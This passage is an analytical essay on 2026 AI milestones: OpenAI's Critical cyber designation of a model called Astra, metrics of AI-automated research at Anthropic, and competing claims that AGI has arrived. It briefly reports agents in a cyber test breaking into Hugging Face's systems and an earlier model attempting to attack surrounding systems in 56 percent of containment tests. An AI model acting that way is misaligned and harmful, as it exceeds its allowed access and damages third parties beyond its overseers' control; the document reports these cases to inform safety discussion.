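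A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

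The designation followed on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level, and found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test. In an expert-led assessment, it also built a complete attack on a hardened browser that took effect when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

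OpenAI had to use judgement even with a written rule. The definition requires attacks on "many" systems, but the expert-led examples it described cover one browser and one operating system. The company also wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and decided whether the threshold had been met. Still, outsiders can compare the evidence with a definition published beforehand, which is harder for the claim that Astra is AGI.

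### Was the margin enough?

OpenAI recognised this ability before release rather than before training, so only the public had advance notice. The company's announcements do not describe a forecast, made before training, that Astra would reach Critical.

OpenAI said the margin was sufficient for release. It delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. In tests designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch attempts the model did not refuse.

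The warning margin was too small to prevent delays in development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18 because their computing environments did not yet meet the new standard. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned run only on August 28. Much of this delay would have been unnecessary if the controls had been ready when the test results arrived.

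Part of the delay was due to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so the agents were using models that OpenAI had not designated Critical. A threshold for ability alone would not have prevented the incident, because the harm also depended on what the agents tried to do and how well OpenAI had contained them. In later tests that imitated the conditions of the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

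About seven months passed between the first High model and the Critical designation. OpenAI could have completed its August security work in that time if it had started when it reached High. The lower level gave a usable warning, but OpenAI did not respond with all the preparation the next level required. OpenAI has since said it needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

AISI's trend gave a less reliable warning. In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, already much shorter than its November estimate, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, six months at the February rate would raise that to about 40 minutes,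 but Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of at least eight hours, on every attempt.

AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models had reached the limit of its tests. It had also said its fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a law. Anyone who had set a warning level from that curve would have had much less notice than planned. The narrow range from 4.1 to 5.0 months measured how much the estimate depended on each past model, and could not show whether the next model would follow the trend.

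### Warning of superintelligence from AI research

Automated AI research is the milestone on Toner's list most closely connected to superintelligence, because it could start a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that was.

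Full automation would not be enough for an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose the speed at which ability improves is proportional to ability^r. Each doubling of ability then multiplies the time to the next one by 2^(1−r). If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
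|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Tenth | 78 | 12 | 3.4 |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds more people or computers. At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to less than eight years however many doublings there are, so ability in the model becomes infinite by a fixed date. Real systems would meet some limit first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth also requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each new generation doubled ability but took at least three months to build, growth could never exceed one doubling every three months, which would still multiply ability by 16 in a year.

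The table also shows why the progress curve alone gives a late warning. After two doublings, the accelerating system is only about four months ahead of the slowing one, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. Earlier warning requires measuring the loop itself, including how much AI contributes to research and how much that research improves AI.

### What the companies have measured

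Most of the evidence comes from AI companies describing their own work:

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic, partly using AI to rate the work |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 amount | Anthropic |
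| Productivity gain that Anthropic's technical staff attribute to Claude | About fourfold | Staff survey by Anthropic |
| Rate of progress at Anthropic since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's unpublished data |

The first row comes from Anthropic's automation index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard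 method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

The share of the work that AI does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all of it would take 74 percent of the original time, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half the work instantly. Code output is an even weaker guide to the pace of progress, since the figures on merged code in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* don't show how much the code improved the next model.

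Anthropic's own test for dangerous acceleration, whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, is closer to what matters. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below this threshold, but it includes acceleration from any cause. METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same guess to METR's 95 percent interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached this threshold.

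A capability milestone needs a success rate as well as a description. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But by October, its agents still failed about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, by its own estimate. Both statements could be true if the definition allows an intern to fail often.

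Outsiders can also watch a few other signs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research budgets goes to capital such as computers, and how often AI systems subvert human control. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looks at the price of compute, which should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than manufacturers can increase supply. He saw possible signs of this, but thought AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

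### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues express the feedback condition in terms a company could measure. By their figures, raising a model's ability by one ECI point requires about 15 percent more efficient algorithms. They also assume that 15 percent more research effort eventually produces 15 percent more efficiency, because research effort and efficiency have both recently tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. If the gain is smaller, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

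They then make a rough estimate of the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. If Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that period, the gain was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent per point

which is below the 15 percent required. To reach the requirement, the engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

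Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an overestimate, because it comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the recent gain could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, enough to sustain the loop.

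The requirement is also uncertain because it depends on how fast efficiency is rising. One estimate is tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort still tripled, the loop would need only about 7 percent per point and would already sustain itself. But tenfold efficiency gains and the growth in training compute would together imply an ECI rise of about 25 points a year. Epoch AI observes 14 or 15 for public models, which fits the estimate of threefold efficiency gains better.

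Naam calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of the difference could come from how far we trust self-reported productivity gains. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If we use these instead of the fourfold gain, the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps Naam's range.

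Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that further progress will need ever more compute and money. He grants that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He published his case in September, before METR's findings at Anthropic, and relied partly on the absence of any visible acceleration. That part of his argument is now weaker, but progress can accelerate without a self-sustaining loop. A company could progress twice as fast with AI's help and then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

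A loop could also run strongly for a while and then stall. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI made the first half free, the total cost would fall only by half. Research also needs compute for experiments, so faster thinking helps less if every idea still has to wait for compute to test it. Experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

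Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce superintelligence, because it might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Progress on the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones lagged for lack of suitable data. Patel (2026), less cautious in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to bring AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, partly because AI has advanced so quickly in areas where a computer can check the answer. His forecast depends on progress spreading from those areas to work that is harder to check.

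METR's findings led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi asked what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to show, since the companies had already described much of the acceleration. Forecasters who had written down in advance which result would change their dates could have answered him. One might have decided, for example, to bring a date forward if a company showed a gain of more than 15 percent per ECI point in a controlled experiment.

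Faster AI research also affects every other warning level. The regulator who needed six months' notice of dangerous hacking set her level at 3.3 hours, assuming that the length of task AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months. If AI progressed twice as fast, six months would cover more than two and a half doublings, and she would have to lower the level to about 1.4 hours.

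## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

The claims in September 2026 that Astra was AGI came with no pass mark, unlike OpenAI's finding about the model's hacking ability, so anyone who wanted to check them had to choose a test first.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had predicted one big moment, but that AGI had come in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree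 AGI had arrived. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would meet most people's threshold.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. In March, Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) had already reported him declaring AGI. According to TechSpot, he pointed that time to the success of OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act as agents. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra's release in September, unless Huang had changed his definition.

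Huang's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from other people, though it doesn't make his claim false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument is compatible with Huang's claim, since a system could match people at most tasks and still be unsafe.

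Even the definition behind the claims is disputed. According to TNW, Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, asks which humans the description refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with which tools (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

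In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says he is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Such a failure would refute the claim only if the definition of AGI requires every ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would give it little weight, because they expect even a highly intelligent machine to make strange errors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

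### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A player must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a solution. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is close to Chollet's measure of intelligence.

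ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

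The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games. With the Standard harness, it probably failed mostly because it lost track of what it had already worked out.

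OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on the same harness. That is still a very large improvement over Sol.

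The right score depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what the system can do as its developer built it, which is what Burnell and colleagues recommend testing. It is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their earlier moves without choosing which notes to keep. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

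ARC Prize also compared how quickly people and Astra learned. It had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, used the median number of actions among those who completed it as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games. The test's designers had thought harder than most about what AI lacked, but they were still surprised within six months of launching it.

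The comparison between Astra and human testers changes if efficiency is measured by cost instead of the number of actions. ARC Prize's testers earned about $18 per completed game, including a bonus, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000. That run would have had to cover more than 1,000 games to match the testers' cost per game. The foundation doesn't specify in its definition of AGI whether efficiency means fewer actions or lower costs.

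ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, the foundation had said that solving it would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. By the foundation's definition, a system that can't learn games that people can learn isn't AGI, but learning them shows only some of the skills the definition requires.

### What the other tests would need

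The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests proposed by researchers over several decades. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, its table includes only evidence from earlier GPT models. The table also has only such evidence for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. The comparison also covers tests such as the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee.

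Combining evidence from different systems can also make the case look stronger than it is. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The result may be good evidence of OpenAI's progress, but Astra did not achieve it alone.

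At the end of 2024, the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a list of ten tasks and decided that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes work are relevant to the last two, but neither tests the task exactly as Marcus and Brundage wrote it. Even if Astra could do both, it would need six more to reach eight. At Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten, and that he would like to see how Astra did (*On Progress Toward AGI*).

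On Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale, whether AGI has arrived depends on which level is required. In 2023, DeepMind's researchers put ChatGPT at the lowest level of AGI, "Emerging", so by that standard a form of AGI arrived long before Astra. The next level, "Competent", requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most tasks.

Most of Astra's published scores can't show whether it performs as well as a skilled worker. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These are shares of the available marks, and skilled workers would have to take the same tests before anyone could tell whether they score higher or lower. ARC-AGI-3 does have human results, but they come from the general public and cover only one kind of puzzle.

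Astra would need full marks on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' score to count as AGI, including long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Whether Astra stores anything depends partly on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that writing notes in a scratchpad had worked surprisingly well, and that he considered it a detail whether a system's memory is in its parameters or its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long prompts that stand in for memory as a workaround that hides a missing ability. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores raise a similar issue, because most of the difference between them came from software that helped Astra retain earlier work.

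*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, gives the easiest definition to meet. It describes AGI as arriving in four stages. The first requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and to carry out related tasks over several days. Limiting the system to one domain removes most of what "general" usually means.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | Evidence still missing |
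|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | No (62.7%) | None for this test |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Yes, for these games (99.9%) | Results on open-ended tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown | Eight successes on the tasks as written |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level | Not shown | Scores of skilled adults on the same tests |
| Ten-ability score | Not shown | Full marks on all ten, including memory |
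| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Results across most kinds of paid work |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes, according to Forrester | An independent check |

The public evidence supports the claim that Astra learns unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people. It does not support Huang's unqualified claim under any of the demanding definitions, though it does not refute it under every one.

### Would a complete set of results settle it?

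Kapoor and Narayanan would expect the dispute to continue even if someone filled in every gap. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects on the world, but a tester can examine only the system. Their paper *AGI is not a milestone* sorts definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a fault in each.

No laboratory can apply a definition of AGI based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did.

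A definition of AGI based on internal processes requires a system to understand, reason or learn as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they test behaviour instead, and developers then build systems that pass the tests without humanlike internal processes. Such a definition may also be too strict, since an AI system could transform the economy without understanding some things a toddler does.

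Behavioural definitions of AGI usually rely on benchmark scores. These definitions may be too weak, because developers can raise the scores without making the system useful for real work. Brockman told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about now, which is close to the conclusion that people can identify AGI only in retrospect.

One reply is that an imperfect test can still be informative. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system could do most of her firm's office work. Systems that could do it pass a certain test 90 percent of the time, and systems that couldn't pass it 30 percent of the time. If the system passes, her estimate should rise to

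(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56 percent

If the system fails the test, her estimate should fall to about 6 percent. The test doesn't establish what the system will do in her firm, but she would be foolish to ignore it and wait to see how things turn out. The objection about benchmarks is also weaker for ARC-AGI-3 than for a published exam, because part of the test uses games that ARC Prize has not released.

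Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. Investors' indifference to Huang's declaration, described in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), is consistent with this, but they may already have known about Astra's abilities. By contrast, OpenAI had paused some of its work on the model because of what it found about a specific ability, hacking.

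The most important reply comes from Kapoor and Narayanan themselves. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because data collection, computing power and researchers' habit of following fashionable ideas would all slow it down. But they accept that they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement could then have some abrupt effects, and that early warning systems for it are important. This is a large exception to the essay's subtitle, which denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They add that definitions of AGI would not give that warning, since either AGI or self-improvement could arrive well before the other. Like Toner, they advise watching for the specific ability.

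### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the claim "this system is AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks. He replaces it with

AGI(A | T, µ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is the set of tasks, µ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget of computation, memory, time, practice and tools. If any of these is missing, the claim is undefined, and there is nothing to call true or false.

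Suppose a system succeeds at 90 percent of office tasks and 20 percent of household tasks, and the pass mark is 70 percent. If office tasks make up 80 percent of the test, the system scores 76 percent and passes. If they make up 30 percent, it scores 41 percent and fails. Two people could therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. In a real example, Astra received two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same tasks under different conditions.

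Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can remove a system's AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1 percent of the tasks can change the average score by at most 1 percentage point, so a system that scored 76 percent would still pass. But slightly rewording every task might also count as a small change, and it could lower the score a lot if the system depended on familiar wording. A careful tester would therefore test the system on reworded tasks before announcing a result.

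His last result is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case, even if the system itself carries it out. The argument extends a theorem from computer science that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs will do. The result rules out a test that is always right about all possible systems, but a tester usually wants an estimate for one system. With 1,000 tasks drawn at random from an agreed set, she could measure that system's success rate to within about 3 percentage points, although agreeing on the set is harder than taking the measurement.

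### A contract that needed an answer

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so one party would have judged a vague question whose answer affected both.

The later profit threshold of about $100 billion was easier to check because accountants can measure profits, but it was a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow product, and a very capable system could lose money. The expert panel dealt with the conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone, but experts still need a definition to apply.

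By the time Brockman spoke of an AGI era, the clause no longer applied, so his remark had no effect on OpenAI's payments. If the panel had still had a role, OpenAI could have asked it to rule on Astra. Its members would have had to choose between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and decide whether notes count as memory and whether success on tests shows that a system can do most paid work. A great deal of money could have depended on judgements that no measurement could settle. Companies that want to share the risk of rapid progress would do better to tie payments to dates, revenue or a test they specify together in advance.

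### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that disputes like this would continue until AGI existed. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They put students in a room to fill out a questionnaire, then let in smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

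Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to act as a student who was alone (75 percent), someone would have responded in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky attributes the difference to each student trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so that everyone saw calm people.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no equivalent. He thought there might be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but people could always dispute it, and nothing short of a working AGI would make it socially safe to act.

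He supports this with cases of experts surprised by their own success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI experts for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers, one of which was that no system would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 percent, and within months researchers reported about 70 percent.

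These cases show that an expert can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases where the expert was wrong. Fermi's forecast left a 10 percent chance of success, so it wasn't absurd even though it turned out wrong. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Yudkowsky answers that nobody else could have known at the time which expert to believe. That answer is weaker when forecasters can publish numbers and build a track record, as they now do for AI.

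Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, that fire alarms are the wrong model for public discussion of AGI. She questioned how much of people's inaction comes from fear of embarrassment, and pointed out that besides removing that fear, an alarm adds evidence and interrupts what people are doing. She argued that groups can act on a danger without a single alarm, as evidence builds up and more people speak openly about it. If she is right, the absence of an agreed sign matters much less than Yudkowsky thought.

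The 2026 dispute fits Yudkowsky's prediction about agreement. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to solved within months, but informed people still disagreed about what this meant. His exception for a working AGI may have been too generous, because if Huang is right about Astra, AGI exists and many experts do not recognise it.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, but named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence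 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*).

The proof was much easier to assess than Musk's claim. Inc. Russia reports that by November 27 a mathematician at MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. The institute that offers a prize for the problem had not yet recognised it as solved. Mathematicians broadly agree on what would count as a solution, whereas Musk and LeCun had not agreed on which tasks a superintelligence must be able to do. One proof, even an important one, is also far from showing that an AI is better than the best people at nearly everything. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in response to that month's scientific results, so he evidently did not think it had already arrived.

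The events of 2026 fit less well with Yudkowsky's account, in which he imagined the heads of major AI research groups still dismissing the danger near the end. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. OpenAI also paused work on Astra because of its written cyber threshold, without waiting for agreement about AGI. This supports Grace's view that people can act without a general alarm, though it doesn't show that they will act early enough.

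People who disagree about AI can also agree in advance on a test. Marcus and Brundage expect very different things from AI, but they have bet on whether a system will complete at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If one does, the bet will be settled even if they still disagree about whether to call the system AGI.
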